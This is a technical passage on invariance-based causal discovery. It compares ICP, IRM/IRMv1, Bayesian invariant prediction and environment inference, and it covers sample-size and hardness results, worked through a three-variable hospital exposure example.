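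Environments can also differ too much, since invariance can be checked only where their feature ranges overlap. Patel notes that strong interventions make invariance informative by changing the features a lot, but these changes also reduce that overlap.

The extreme case is a feature that identifies the environment, such as a hospital's logo printed in the corner of its X-rays. Once the logo is known, the hospital adds no information about the outcome, so the outcome is independent of the environment given any set of features that contains the logo. This holds because no two cases from different hospitals share a logo and therefore can't be compared. A search through many features won't automatically exclude such a feature, so it is sensible to remove features that reveal where a case comes from before any test.

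A model such as a straight line can bridge the gap between ranges, but the result then depends on the line being right. If damage grows with the square of exposure, the slope is about 2 among workers with exposure near 1 and about 6 among those with exposure near 3. A linear test on these two groups would reject exposure, even though the same mechanism produced all the damage. A flexible model avoids this false rejection, but where the ranges don't overlap, it can fit almost any pair of relations with a single curve. Non-overlapping ranges also make several statistical tests unreliable at any realistic sample size.

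### Environments inferred from the data

Many data sets don't record where each case was collected, so some methods try to reconstruct the environments from the data. The best known is EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning), which Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel proposed in 2021. It trains an ordinary model, then divides the data into groups that maximize IRM's penalty for that model, which makes the model look as unstable as possible. If a model relies on the landscape to classify photographs of cows and camels, one group would contain typical pictures and the other would contain cows on sand and camels on grass. IRM can then use the two groups as environments.

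This works if the first model relied on the spurious feature. In the three-variable example, a model that relies on the test result might lead to a split between patients whose test overstates the damage and those whose test understates it. The test's noise is independent of exposure and damage, so damage has the same relation to exposure in both groups but a different relation to the test result. A model that relies on exposure could instead lead to a split between patients with more damage than their exposure predicts and patients with less. Among patients with exposure x, the average damage is then about x + 0.8 in one group and x − 0.8 in the other, so exposure, the true parent, fails the invariance test. Splitting on the model's errors here selects patients by their outcome, which has the same consequence as an environment that acts on Y.

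Better algorithms can't remove the problem in general. Lin, Zhu and colleagues, who introduced a method named ZIN in 2022, proved that nobody can identify the invariant features from pooled features and outcomes without further information or assumptions. The three-variable example shows why. With s² = t² = 1, the data have the same joint distribution as data from a reversed world, in which

- X2 has variance 3,
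- Y = (2/3)X2 + noise of variance 2/3,
- X1 = (1/2)Y + noise of variance 1/2.

X1 is the parent in the original world, and X2 is the parent in the reversed world. An algorithm that receives only the pooled table must give the same answer in both worlds, so it will be wrong in one of them.

Lin and colleagues also give two conditions under which extra recorded variables, such as the time and place of each measurement, can solve the problem. The variables must carry no information about the outcome beyond what the invariant features provide, and splitting the data by them must reveal that every spurious feature is unstable. Recorded environments have to meet nearly the same requirements. Inferred environments may still help train a more robust predictor, but any finding that a feature is invariant across them depends on the assumption used to split the data.

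### Measuring diversity

Whether the available environments differ enough is partly measurable. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, divide the features into an invariant part and a spurious part and define a separation γ between environments. Let μ_{e,j}(x) be the mean of spurious feature j in environment e among cases whose invariant features equal x. Then

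γ² = E[ max_j ( max_e μ_{e,j}(x) − min_e μ_{e,j}(x) )² ],

where the expectation is over x. In other words, one finds the spurious feature whose mean differs most between environments and takes the typical size of that difference. If γ is zero because the relation of every spurious feature to the outcome is the same everywhere, and the environments differ in nothing else, no amount of data can identify the invariant part.

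A large γ isn't enough, however, because it measures only the feature that moves most. Suppose two tests of the damage Y give A = aY + noise and B = bY + noise, in hospitals where exposure has variance 1, with (a, b) = (1, 2) in the first hospital and (3, 4) in the second. Each test's mean at exposure x differs by 2x between the hospitals, so γ = 2. But B − A equals Y + noise in both hospitals, so a learned representation that computes this difference has a stable relation to the damage, even though A and B are both unstable effects of it.

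Zhou and colleagues repair this with a matrix that records differences in every direction. With m_e as the vector (a, b) for environment e, it is

F = Σ (m_e − m_e′)(m_e − m_e′)ᵀ, summed over all pairs of environments.

The smallest eigenvalue of F is the smallest total squared difference along any direction. For the two hospitals, every entry of F is 4, so its eigenvalues are 8 and 0, and the zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction B − A. In a third hospital with (a, b) = (3, 2), B − A equals −Y + noise. Adding this hospital changes the eigenvalues to 12 and 4, while γ stays at 2.

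In this linear model with Gaussian noise, Zhou and colleagues prove that if F has full rank, the invariant part is identifiable except in rare cases of exact cancellation. Any other candidate of the same dimension contains some spurious direction, and if F has full rank, at least two environments differ along that direction. The rank of F is at most the number of environments minus one, so a hundred spurious directions would require 101 environments, though fewer can suffice when the spurious features vary in a structured way.

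The theory covers only part of what finding causes requires. It assumes that the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment, so γ can be high even if nothing disturbed the parents. γ also compares only means. In the three-variable example, the mean of X2 at exposure x is x regardless of the test's precision, so γ = 0 even though the change in precision exposes X2.

Computing γ also requires knowing which features are invariant, which is what the analyst is trying to find out. Zhou and colleagues therefore propose an estimate that doesn't require this knowledge. They compute each feature's correlation with the outcome in every environment and subtract the smallest correlation from the largest. The estimate is the median of these ranges over all features. The table shows this estimate for the three-variable example, with the residue on workers' clothes (exposure plus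 noise of variance 1) added as a feature. The baseline hospital has s² = t² = 1.

| Feature | Baseline | s² = 4, t² = 1/4 | Range | s² = 1, t² = 1/4 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Test result | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Residue | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Median | | | 0.19 | | 0 |

Comparing the baseline with the hospital that differs in both respects gives an estimate of 0.19. But the correlation for exposure has a larger range than the one for the test result, so anyone who treated a stable correlation as a sign of invariance would discard exposure, the cause, before the test result, the effect. A correlation depends on how much a feature varies, and exposure varies more in the second hospital while its mechanism stays the same. Comparing the baseline with the hospital that differs only in test precision gives an estimate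 of zero, because the change in one feature doesn't affect the median. The separate ranges are more useful here because they correctly show that the test result changed.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the estimate is close to the true median range of the correlations if the correlations of the invariant features hardly change, at least half of the spurious features change noticeably, and the smallest environment has enough data. This median range is a different quantity from γ.

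In their synthetic experiments, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features that a search found from 20% to 100%. They also computed the estimate on the internal features of neural networks trained on standard image sets. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, the estimate was 0.22 in a version with a strong link between bird and background, and 0.42 in a version with that link removed. Between the first version and the second, IRM's accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 74% to 86%. But ordinary training, which makes no use of environments, improved more, from 68% to 84%. Removing the link made the task easier for every method, so this comparison is weak evidence about the benefit of diversity.

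## How much data an invariance test needs

Even when hospitals differ in a way that would expose a wrong feature, the data may not show it, because an analyst sees only a sample from each hospital. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) uses a statistical test to decide whether the samples differ by more than chance. The test can mistakenly accept a set of features that isn't invariant or reject one that is.

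### How ICP tests a set

Peters and colleagues give two versions of the test. The faster one works as follows:

1. Fit a single linear regression of Y on the features in a set S, using the data from all environments together.
2. Compare the residuals (outcomes minus predictions) in each environment with those in the other environments, using a t-test for their means and an F-test for their variances.
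3. Reject S if either test finds a difference at significance level α, usually 0.05, after a correction for running several tests.
4. Do this for every subset of the features, including the empty set, and report the features that all accepted subsets share.

In the three-variable example, exposure X1 causes damage Y, and an imperfect test X2 measures the damage. With unlimited data, step 1 would leave these residual variances:

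| Features used | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 |
| X1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

Only {X1} gives equal variances, so with enough data ICP rejects the other three sets and reports X1.

The slower version fits the regression on all environments but one and checks whether it predicts the remaining environment as well as it should. This catches some differences that the faster version misses. Suppose two hospitals are alike except that one records the test on a reversed scale, where a high reading means little damage. The slope of damage on the reading is 0.67 in one hospital and −0.67 in the other. The pooled slope is zero and the residuals have the same mean and variance in both hospitals, so {X2} passes the faster test at any sample size, but the slower test would reject it.

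Both versions compare only slopes, means and variances. Peters and colleagues give an example in which the distribution of a cause changes shape between environments but keeps its variance. The variance of Y then also stays the same, so the empty set passes even though the full distribution of Y has changed. More data would not help here, but comparing whole distributions would.

### What ICP guarantees

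Let S* be the set of parents of Y, or any other set that is truly invariant. If the test is valid, then

P(the reported features all belong to S*) ≥ 1 − α.

ICP reports only features that all accepted sets share, so if it accepts S*, every reported feature belongs to S*. A valid test rejects S* with probability at most α, so ICP reports a feature outside S* with at most that probability. This bound doesn't depend on the tests of the other sets, so ICP needs no correction for the number of sets it tests, even with 20 features and more than a million sets.

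The guarantee assumes that S* is invariant and that the test rejects S* with probability at most α. The first assumption fails if an environment changes the mechanism of Y. The second can fail if, for example, the analyst uses a linear regression for a curved relation. Even when both assumptions hold, ICP may find no causes, since an empty report always satisfies the guarantee.

ICP also gives confidence intervals for the causal coefficients. For each coefficient, it computes an interval under every accepted set, using zero if the set omits that feature, and takes the union. These unions cover the true coefficients with probability at least 1 − 2α. If ICP accepted both {X1} and {X2} with ten patients per hospital, the union for exposure would be roughly 0.7 to 1.3, plus the separate value 0, because one of the accepted sets omits exposure.

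### Weak data make wrong sets look invariant

A set of features passes when the test fails to reject it, which means only that the data contain no strong evidence against invariance. A small sample rarely contains such evidence, so many wrong sets pass.

In the example, the slope of Y on X2 is 0.67 in hospital 1 and 0.95 in hospital 2, a difference of 0.29. With n patients in each hospital, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.52/√n. The table uses a normal approximation to show how often {X2} would pass a test of the slopes at the 5% level.

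| Patients per hospital | Difference in standard errors | Chance that {X2} passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 58% |
| 25 | 2.8 | 21% |
| 50 | 3.9 | 3% |

With ten patients per hospital, this test would accept the wrong set more often than not.

If the data are too weak to reject {X2}, and ICP accepts both {X1} and {X2}, it reports no causes because the two sets have no feature in common. It can name X2 as a cause only if it wrongly rejects {X1}. An analyst who instead picks the accepted set that predicts best will usually choose one containing X2 whenever {X2} is accepted, since the average squared error is 0.53 for X2 alone and 1 for X1 alone. That analyst will then report X2 as a cause, although it is an effect.

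An empty report from ICP is hard to interpret for the same reason. It could mean that none of the features is a cause, that the hospitals are too similar, or that the sample is too small.

### Tests that reject the true causes

A test can also reject too often, which invalidates ICP's guarantee. Patel compared five tests that allow for curved relations, using synthetic data with ten features, five environments and n = 2,000. The mechanism for Y was a straight line, a rising curve or a curve that levels off. He applied each test to the true parents of Y, which were invariant by construction, so every rejection was a mistake. A valid test at the 5% level should reject them in about 5% of runs. The last column shows how often each test correctly rejected a set made up of the parents and one descendant of Y.

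| Test | False rejections: line | Rising curve | Leveling curve | Rejects parents plus a descendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups by predicted outcome | 0.493 | 0.500 | 0.240 | 0.81 |
| Generalized covariance measure | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.973 | 1.00 |
| Flexible regression, no groups | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.160 | 0.86 |
| Flexible regression, groups by features | 0.067 | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.28 |
| The same, with a local adjustment | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.080 | 0.16 |

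Two natural invariance tests fail badly. The first groups cases with similar predicted outcomes and compares residuals between environments within each group. But cases with the same prediction can have very different features, so the regression's errors can differ between environments even when the mechanism is the same. The second, the generalized covariance measure, requires a model that predicts the environment from the features. When the environments differ strongly, the features predict the environment almost perfectly, and the measure fails.

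Patel chose the fourth test, which groups cases by their features and shuffles the environment labels within each group to see how large a difference chance would produce. Each false-rejection rate comes from 150 runs, so the standard error is about 0.018 if the true rate is 0.05. The rates of 0.067 and 0.060 are therefore compatible with a valid test, but 0.087 is about two standard errors too high. Patel describes the test as only approximately calibrated.

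The chosen test's drawback is low power. Even with n = 2,000, it accepted the set of parents plus a descendant in 72% of runs. Once the test accounts for all the parents, the descendant has little variation left to explain, and dividing the data into groups reduces the effective sample further. Patel considers this acceptable because his search starts with small sets and stops when one passes, so it should accept the parents before it reaches the larger set. That is reasonable for his method, but an analyst who picks the accepted set that predicts best has no such protection, because adding a descendant to the parents usually improves prediction.

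### Choosing among the accepted sets

Patel compared two ways of choosing among the accepted sets. The smallest-set rule returns the smallest accepted set and breaks ties by predictive accuracy. The intersection rule, which ICP uses, returns the features that all accepted sets share. With unlimited data and suitable environments, both return exactly the parents.

His main experiment used synthetic data with five environments and 1,000 features, four of which were parents of Y. A screening step kept the ten most promising features, and the test then examined sets of up to four of them. The results are averages over only eight random models, so one model can change a success rate by 12.5 percentage points. Overlap ranges from 0 (no features in common with the true parents) to 1 (a perfect match).

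| | n = 500 | n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted single features, out of 10 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Accepted sets of four, out of 210 | 25 | 4.0 |
| Overlap, smallest-set rule | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Overlap, intersection rule | 0.00 | 0.41 |

At n = 500 the test accepted almost one single-feature set per model on average, although no single feature was invariant. The smallest-set rule often reported that feature. The intersection rule returned nothing, because the accepted sets, about 25 of them, had no feature in common. One false acceptance can give the smallest-set rule a wrong answer, while false acceptances shrink the intersection toward the empty set. At n = 2,000 the test no longer accepted any single feature, and both rules improved. The smallest-set rule still named 0.62 wrong features per model on average, and the intersection rule named no wrong features.

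The intersection rule is safer only when the test accepts the true parents. At n = 1,000, it selected an average of 0.38 wrong features per model, which Patel attributes to runs where the test rejected the true parents.

Getting every decision right is much harder than getting most of them right. In a smaller experiment with eight features and three parents, the test rejected 92% of the incomplete sets of parents at n = 500, and 94% of the descendants tested alone. But it accepted the parents and rejected every smaller set in only three of the eight models. That number rose to six at n = 1,000 and seven at n = 2,000. Eight features have 37 subsets with fewer than three members. If each decision independently had a 97% chance of being correct, all 37 would be correct only about a third of the time.

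A simpler test can need less data. In the main experiment, ordinary linear ICP reached an overlap of 0.31 at n = 250, while the smallest-set rule with Patel's flexible test reached 0.06. Linear ICP also selected no wrong features at n = 2,000. A linear model was nearly right in this experiment because the mechanism of Y was a straight line with a small ripple. If the mechanism were more strongly curved, the linear test could reject the true parents.

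### Giving each set a probability

Accepting or rejecting a set discards information about how close the decision was. In Bayesian Invariant Prediction (BIP), Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, instead calculate a probability for every set. For each set S, the method fits the distribution of Y given the features in S once to the pooled data, which gives g, and once to each environment separately, which gives p_e. The probability of S given the data is then proportional to

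P(S) × ∏ g(y | x_S) / p_e(y | x_S),

where P(S) is the prior probability of S and the product runs over all observations. If S is invariant, the pooled fit describes each environment about as well as that environment's own fit, and the product stays moderate. If S is not invariant, the pooled fit loses a little on an average observation, and these losses multiply.

The following table applies this to the three-variable example. We give the four sets equal prior probabilities, set the logarithm of each product to its expected value, and ignore errors in the fitted regressions.

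| Set | Average loss per patient (log scale) | Probability, 10 patients per hospital | Probability, 50 per hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.006 |
| X1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| X2 | 0.14 | 0.04 | below 0.001 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.10 | 0.09 | below 0.001 |

With ten patients per hospital, {X1} is the most probable set but far from certain. With 50, it is nearly certain. The empty set takes the most data to rule out because it has the smallest loss per patient.

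Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the true invariant set is the only invariant one, the total probability of all other sets shrinks at a rate of order

R · exp(−κ n |E| μ).

In this bound, n is the number of observations per environment, |E| is the number of environments, and κ is a constant between 0 and 1. The smallest average loss among the wrong sets, μ, measures how different the environments are. R grows with the number of sets the prior allows and with how strongly the prior favors wrong ones. In the example, μ is 0.05. If the second hospital had s² = 2 and t² = 1/2 instead of s² = 4 and t² = 1/4, μ would fall to 0.01, and the same certainty would require about five times as many patients.

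When several sets are invariant, the probability spreads over them. For the two hospitals that share a test, both {X1} and {X1, X2} are invariant, so more patients from these hospitals won't settle which is the parent set. The method then shows that exposure belongs in the set and that the data aren't enough to tell whether the test result does. This is more informative than a single answer, and Wu and colleagues recommend reporting each feature's probability of inclusion in such cases. In one of their synthetic data sets, the probability was spread over several sets when there were two environments and concentrated on one set when they added a third environment.

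However, the assumption that only one set is invariant is strong, because adding a harmless non-descendant of Y, such as the toxin residue on clothes, to Y's parents gives another invariant set. With two hospitals and equal priors, the probability stays split between {exposure} and {exposure, residue} no matter how many patients the analyst adds. A prior that favors small sets would help. The simulations by Wu and colleagues avoid this problem because each variable can depend on all earlier ones, and every feature before Y counts as part of the true set.

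In those simulations, BIP found the exact set more often than ICP when there were few environments. With ten features and few environments, ICP returned nothing in most runs, while BIP named more wrong features than ICP did. By 20 environments, both methods were nearly always right. BIP is therefore better for an analyst who wants a best guess, and ICP for one who wants to avoid naming a false cause.

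With 450 features, BIP can't examine every set, so Wu and colleagues use an approximation that gives each feature a separate probability. As the number of environments approached 40, this version found the exact set in nearly all runs, while ICP almost never did. But ICP searched only ten features chosen by a preliminary regression, and it failed mainly because of that screening. The results are therefore better evidence about the effect of screening than about the two criteria.

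The approximation also can't express "either A or B", because it gives A and B separate probabilities. If {A} and {B} are equally probable, giving A and B a probability of one half each puts a quarter of the total on {A, B} and another quarter on the empty set, although the data may exclude both of those sets.

### How the required sample grows

In the slope calculation, the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n. Detecting a difference half as large therefore takes four times as many patients. A test at the 5% level needs about 26 patients per hospital to reject {X2} with 80% probability. If the slopes differed by 0.14 instead of 0.29, with the same noise, the test would need about 103 per hospital.

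Zhou and colleagues prove a similar rule for finding k invariant directions among d dimensions in linear models with Gaussian noise. Their critical sample size per environment is

n* = C · k(d − k) / (|E| γ²),

where γ is the separation between environments from the previous section and C is a constant that depends on the noise and on how strongly the features are correlated. The term k(d − k) is the number of parameters needed to specify k directions in d dimensions. With more than 2n* observations per environment, some method can estimate the invariant directions with an error that shrinks as n grows. With fewer than n*/2, every method has a large error in the worst case.

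With d = 10, k = 4, eight environments and γ = 0.5, n* = C · 24 / (8 × 0.25) = 12C. Halving γ to 0.25 quadruples the requirement to 48C. If C were 10, this would be an increase from 120 to 480 patients per hospital. C is unknown in practice, so an analyst can use the formula to compare designs but not to decide how many patients to recruit.

Adding environments reduces the number of samples the formula requires from each one, but multiplying both sides by |E| shows that the total stays the same. Additional environments also contribute new differences. The theorem requires enough of these to cover all d − k spurious directions, which takes at least seven environments in this case.

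The experiments by Zhou and colleagues agree with the general pattern, though they don't test the theorem directly. Most of their synthetic data had d = 20 and k = 4. The theorem's assumption would require 17 environments for those values, but they used four. Raising n from 200 to 2,000 increased the share of invariant features found from 70% to 100%, and increasing the signal-to-noise ratio tenfold raised it from 75% to 93%.

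They also trained invariant risk minimization (IRM) on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with misleading colors. With 500 training images, it was 10 points less accurate than a model trained on gray images, and with 2,000 it was 2 points less accurate. But the gap for ordinary training also shrank, from 13 points to 3, so most of the improvement was a general benefit of more data.

Patel's flexible test has a less favorable threshold. The number of features matters little, because it enters only through its logarithm. The required n grows as

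(1/margin)^(1/(2b)).

The margin is the smallest squared difference between environments among the wrong sets, and b, which is at most 1/2, describes how quickly the flexible fit improves with more data. When b = 1/2, the best case, halving the difference quadruples n, as in the slope calculation. When b = 1/4, it multiplies n by 16.

Even an ideal method needs a minimum amount of data. Goddard, Xiang and Soloveychik (2022), in *Lower Bounds on the Error Probability for Invariant Causal Prediction*, treat the search for a cause like decoding a message sent over a noisy channel. The candidate features are the possible messages, the true cause is the one sent, and the outcome is the noisy signal received. They assume two environments and exactly one cause among m candidates, with a known coefficient of 1 and Gaussian noise of variance 1. ICP has to work without this knowledge, so its task can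 only be harder. In this setting, the smallest possible error probability falls roughly as

exp(−n v m / (4(m − 1))),

where n is the total number of observations and v is the largest average squared value that a feature may have. For three candidates and v = 0.6, this factor is about 0.01 at n = 20.

In simulations, both versions of ICP made errors well above this limit. This is partly because the simulated features had only a third of the average squared value that the limit allows, and so gave a weaker signal.

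Goddard and colleagues also gradually changed the data from a best case, with very different environments, to a worst case, with identical ones. In the worst case the error stayed at (m − 1)/m at every sample size, the same as random guessing. They conclude that more data can't help when the environments are identical. This is true for ICP, because the empty set then always passes. But the experiment only weakly supports the conclusion, because all candidate features in the worst case had the same values, so no method could distinguish them, whatever the environments were like.

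If each environment has too few observations, an analyst can merge similar environments. Wu and colleagues did this with yeast data because each of the 1,479 gene deletions had been measured only once, and one sample is not enough to estimate a distribution. Peters and colleagues note that merging gives each test more power but leaves fewer differences that could expose a wrong set of features. An analyst may try several groupings and combine the results, but should then use a stricter significance level.

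### The cost of searching every set

The number of sets of features doubles with each feature added. Twenty features have about a million subsets, and 450 have more than 10¹³⁵. ICP can sometimes stop early, for example when it accepts the empty set or two sets with no feature in common, because its final report will then be empty. To return a cause, however, it generally has to test every set.

Probably no algorithm can find an exactly invariant solution quickly in every case. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Yihong Gu, Cong Fang and colleagues that the problem is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved every instance in polynomial time could therefore be used to solve many other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The result concerns the hardest instances, and typical data may be easier.

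Zhou and colleagues prove a different kind of hardness result, for randomly drawn data. They assume there is a prediction problem in which a few features, hidden among many, predict the outcome Y. An exhaustive search can find these features from a moderate sample, but no fast algorithm can. They then copy this problem into several environments and add one spurious feature whose link to Y changes between them. Any fast algorithm that found the invariant direction would also solve the original problem, which contradicts the assumption.

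The assumption is motivated by the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the assumption follows from the hardness of that problem. In their construction, the single spurious feature is easy to spot, so the difficulty lies in the prediction problem. The theorem therefore shows that having several environments doesn't make a hard prediction problem easy, but it doesn't show that checking invariance is itself the hard part.

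In their synthetic experiments, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer samples than the best fast method to reach the same accuracy. It is therefore the better choice for an analyst with few patients and few features. With d = 20 and k = 4, there are only 4,845 sets of the right size to search. Fast methods can come close to the best possible accuracy when the data have helpful structure, such as invariant features that are uncorrelated with the spurious ones within each environment.

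With many features, the usual shortcuts are to limit the size of the sets or to screen the features first. If an analyst assumes that at most three of 20 features are causes, the number of sets to test falls from about a million to 1,351. Screening keeps only the features that predict Y well in the pooled data. Peters and colleagues show that if it keeps all the causes with probability at least 1 − α, ICP's guarantee weakens only from 1 − α to 1 − 2α.

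That condition is hard to meet. In Patel's main experiment, the screening kept 84% of the parents on average at n = 2,000, and the invariance test can't recover a parent that the screening has dropped. With 1,000 features in total, keeping 14 instead of 6 increased the overlap with the true parents from 0.03 to 0.59, even though the number of sets to test rose from 56 to 1,470. An analyst who has to screen should therefore keep as many features as computing time allows.

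## How a training penalty can accept the wrong features

Analysts can use invariant risk minimization (IRM) when testing every set of features is impractical, as with photographs. In practice, they replace IRM's invariance condition with a training penalty, but a model that relies on an effect of the outcome can have a penalty of zero, even with unlimited data from each environment.

### From IRM to IRMv1

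IRM trains a representation Φ together with a predictor w on top of it. Arjovsky and colleagues state the training problem as

minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every environment e, no other predictor on top of Φ has a lower error than w.

R_e is the average error in environment e, and w∘Φ is the complete model. Without the constraint, this would be ordinary training (ERM).

To check the constraint directly, one would have to find the best predictor for every environment each time Φ changes. IRMv1 avoids this with two simplifications. It restricts w to a single number that multiplies Φ. And because doubling Φ and halving w leaves every prediction unchanged, it fixes w at 1, so that Φ is itself the model's prediction. The objective becomes

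minimize Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · D_e² ] over Φ, where D_e is the derivative of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w at w = 1.

The derivative D_e measures how the error in environment e would change if one scaled all predictions slightly up or down. With the usual error measures, if D_e is zero, no rescaling would reduce the error in that environment. The penalty has weight λ, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

A more obvious penalty would be the squared distance between w and the best predictor in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues rejected it because it jumps, whereas the derivative changes smoothly. As the representation shrinks a spurious feature toward zero, the best predictor compensates by multiplying that feature by an ever larger coefficient, so the distance penalty doesn't vanish until the feature is completely gone.

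With squared error, D_e = 2(E_e[Φ²] − E_e[ΦY]), so the penalty is zero exactly when

E_e[Φ²] = E_e[ΦY] in every environment.

This is only one equation per environment, and many models can satisfy it. When it holds, the error simplifies to E_e[Y²] − E_e[Φ²]. Among models with zero penalty, training therefore favors the one with the largest average squared prediction, whether its predictions come from causes or effects.

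Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that a non-invariant predictor could have zero penalty. They expected the error term to remove such predictors in general, but left open whether some would remain despite both terms.

### A wrong predictor with zero penalty

In the three-variable example, exposure X1 causes damage Y, which affects the test result X2. The original two hospitals differ in the variance of exposure (s² = 1 and 4) and in the noise of the test (t² = 1 and 1/4). The following calculation was done for this report and is not a published result.

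Let Φ = aX1 + bX2. The condition for zero penalty is then

- a² + 2ab + 3b² = a + 2b in hospital 1,
- 4a² + 8ab + 5.25b² = 4a + 5b in hospital 2.

Subtracting the second equation from four times the first gives 6.75b² = 3b, so b is either 0 or 4/9. If b = 0, then a is 0 or 1. If b = 4/9, then a is about 0.603 or −0.492. The table shows the squared errors of these four solutions, including those in a third hospital with a poor test (s² = 1, t² = 9).

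| Predictor with zero penalty | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Poor test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.603·X1 + 0.444·X2 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 2.1 |
| −0.492·X1 + 0.444·X2 | 1.60 | 4.74 | 3.2 |

IRMv1 with a large λ therefore selects a predictor very close to 0.603·X1 + 0.444·X2. Its error is about half that of exposure alone in hospital 1 and about a third in hospital 2. But this predictor relies on an effect of the damage, and when the test is poor, its error is twice that of exposure alone. The ERM model does even worse in that case, with an error of about 3.6.

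The simplifications in IRMv1 are not to blame here. All variables are Gaussian with mean zero, so the mean of Y given Φ is a straight line through the origin. Zero penalty makes its slope 1 in both hospitals, so

E_e[Y | Φ] = Φ for both hospitals.

This is the invariance that the original IRM problem requires. The residual variance of Y around this mean still differs between hospitals, at 0.51 in hospital 1 and 0.37 in hospital 2. A test that compares residual variances, as invariant causal prediction (ICP) does, would reject Φ with enough data, but IRM compares only means.

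In an earlier example, a test result had the same slope in two hospitals only because the numbers happened to work out that way. Here training makes the slopes equal by setting a and b. Whenever the hospital with more variable exposure also has the more precise test, some combination of X1 and X2 has zero penalty and a lower error in both hospitals than exposure does.

A third hospital can rule out the wrong predictor, which has zero penalty only where s² + 4t² = 5. A hospital with s² = 2 and t² = 3/4 satisfies this equation, so it would not help. One with s² = 1 and t² = 1/4 would leave only exposure and the zero predictor with zero penalty. This agrees with a theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues for linear models, which requires at least d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments for d features and a representation with r independent components. When d = 2 and r = 1, that is three environments.

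### Where IRMv1 fails but IRM does not

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) answered the question that Arjovsky and colleagues had left open. They studied a simplified version of ColoredMNIST, the handwritten digits with misleading colors. The outcome Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X1, the digit, equals Y except for a random flip with probability α. X2, the color, equals Y except for a random flip with probability β. The digit is the invariant feature because α is the same in every environment, while β varies.

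In the original experiment, α was 0.25, and β was 0.1 in one training environment and 0.2 in the other. With these values, IRMv1 with unlimited λ correctly uses only the digit, while ERM mostly follows the color. If the color's relation to the outcome reverses (β = 0.9), ERM gets 90% of cases wrong.

But Kamath and colleagues found a different result with α = 0.1 and training environments with β = 0.2 and 0.25. The table shows their error measure, which is half the squared error.

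| Method | β = 0.2 | β = 0.25 | Reversed color, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, digit only | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with unlimited λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 selects Φ = 0.625·X1 + 0.331·X2, which depends on the color even more than the ERM model does and has a larger error when the color reverses. As λ increases from zero, the solution moves steadily from the ERM model to this one, so a stronger penalty makes the model rely more on the spurious feature.

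This Φ does not satisfy the original IRM condition. When the digit points to +1 and the color to −1, the mean of Y is 0.38 in the first environment and 0.50 in the second, while Φ is 0.29 in both. When both point to +1, Φ is slightly too high. The penalty depends only on one average over all cases, and these errors cancel in that average.

Adding environments doesn't help, because E[Φ²] and E[ΦY] both equal 0.5 + 0.331(1 − 2β) for every β. IRMv1 selects this Φ whenever β is below 0.28 in every training environment. It switches to the digit only if the average β is between 0.29 and 0.71, where color predicts the outcome only weakly.

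Léon Bottou, a co-author of IRM, worked out when this happens. With a = 1 − 2α, the additional solutions are

Φ = X1/(2a) ± √(1/2 − 1/(4a²)) · X2,

and they exist only if a² > 1/2. For a digit that usually agrees with the outcome, this means α < 0.146. The failure therefore arises when the invariant feature is strong, which is why the original experiment with α = 0.25 didn't reveal it.

The effect was milder in real neural networks. Kamath and colleagues trained each method 100 times on colored digit images with randomly chosen settings. IRMv1 clearly beat ERM in the original problem. With α = 0.1, where the theory predicts that IRMv1 should do worse, the two did about equally well. The predicted failure was more visible in a network that processed the digit and the color separately, as the simplified model does.

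### Several invariant predictors, and noisy data

Even the original IRM problem can select a poor predictor when more than one is truly invariant. Kamath and colleagues constructed environments in which the mean of Y is 0.3·X1 given X1 and 0.3·X2 given X2, so each feature alone gives an invariant predictor. The predictor using X1 has an error of 0.47 in every environment. The one using X2 has an error of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ describes how the distribution of X2 differs between environments. If θ is negative in all training environments, IRM selects the predictor using X2. In new environments with θ close to 1/3, that predictor is still invariant but hardly better than always predicting zero.

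Sampling error causes a different problem. Arjovsky and colleagues expected IRM to find an approximately invariant solution when the data are only approximately invariant. Kamath and colleagues tested this with three environments that share α = 0.25. To imitate the errors of a finite sample, they changed α to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251, and changed β by similarly small amounts. After these changes, only the predictor that always outputs zero had a penalty of exactly zero.

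The same happens with the hospitals. If the estimated slope of damage on exposure is 0.98 in one sample and 1.03 in the other, no nonzero multiple of exposure has zero penalty in both. IRMv1 tolerates such differences when λ is small, and in the experiment by Kamath and colleagues its solution hardly changed. When λ was large, however, it abruptly switched to the zero predictor. An analyst therefore can't enforce invariance by making λ as large as possible. Instead, λ would have to grow with the sample size at a suitable rate, and Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

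### How many environments a learned representation needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked how many environments IRM needs. In their model, a label y is +1 or −1, and two groups of hidden features depend on it:

- The invariant features are Gaussian with mean y·μ_c, which is the same everywhere.
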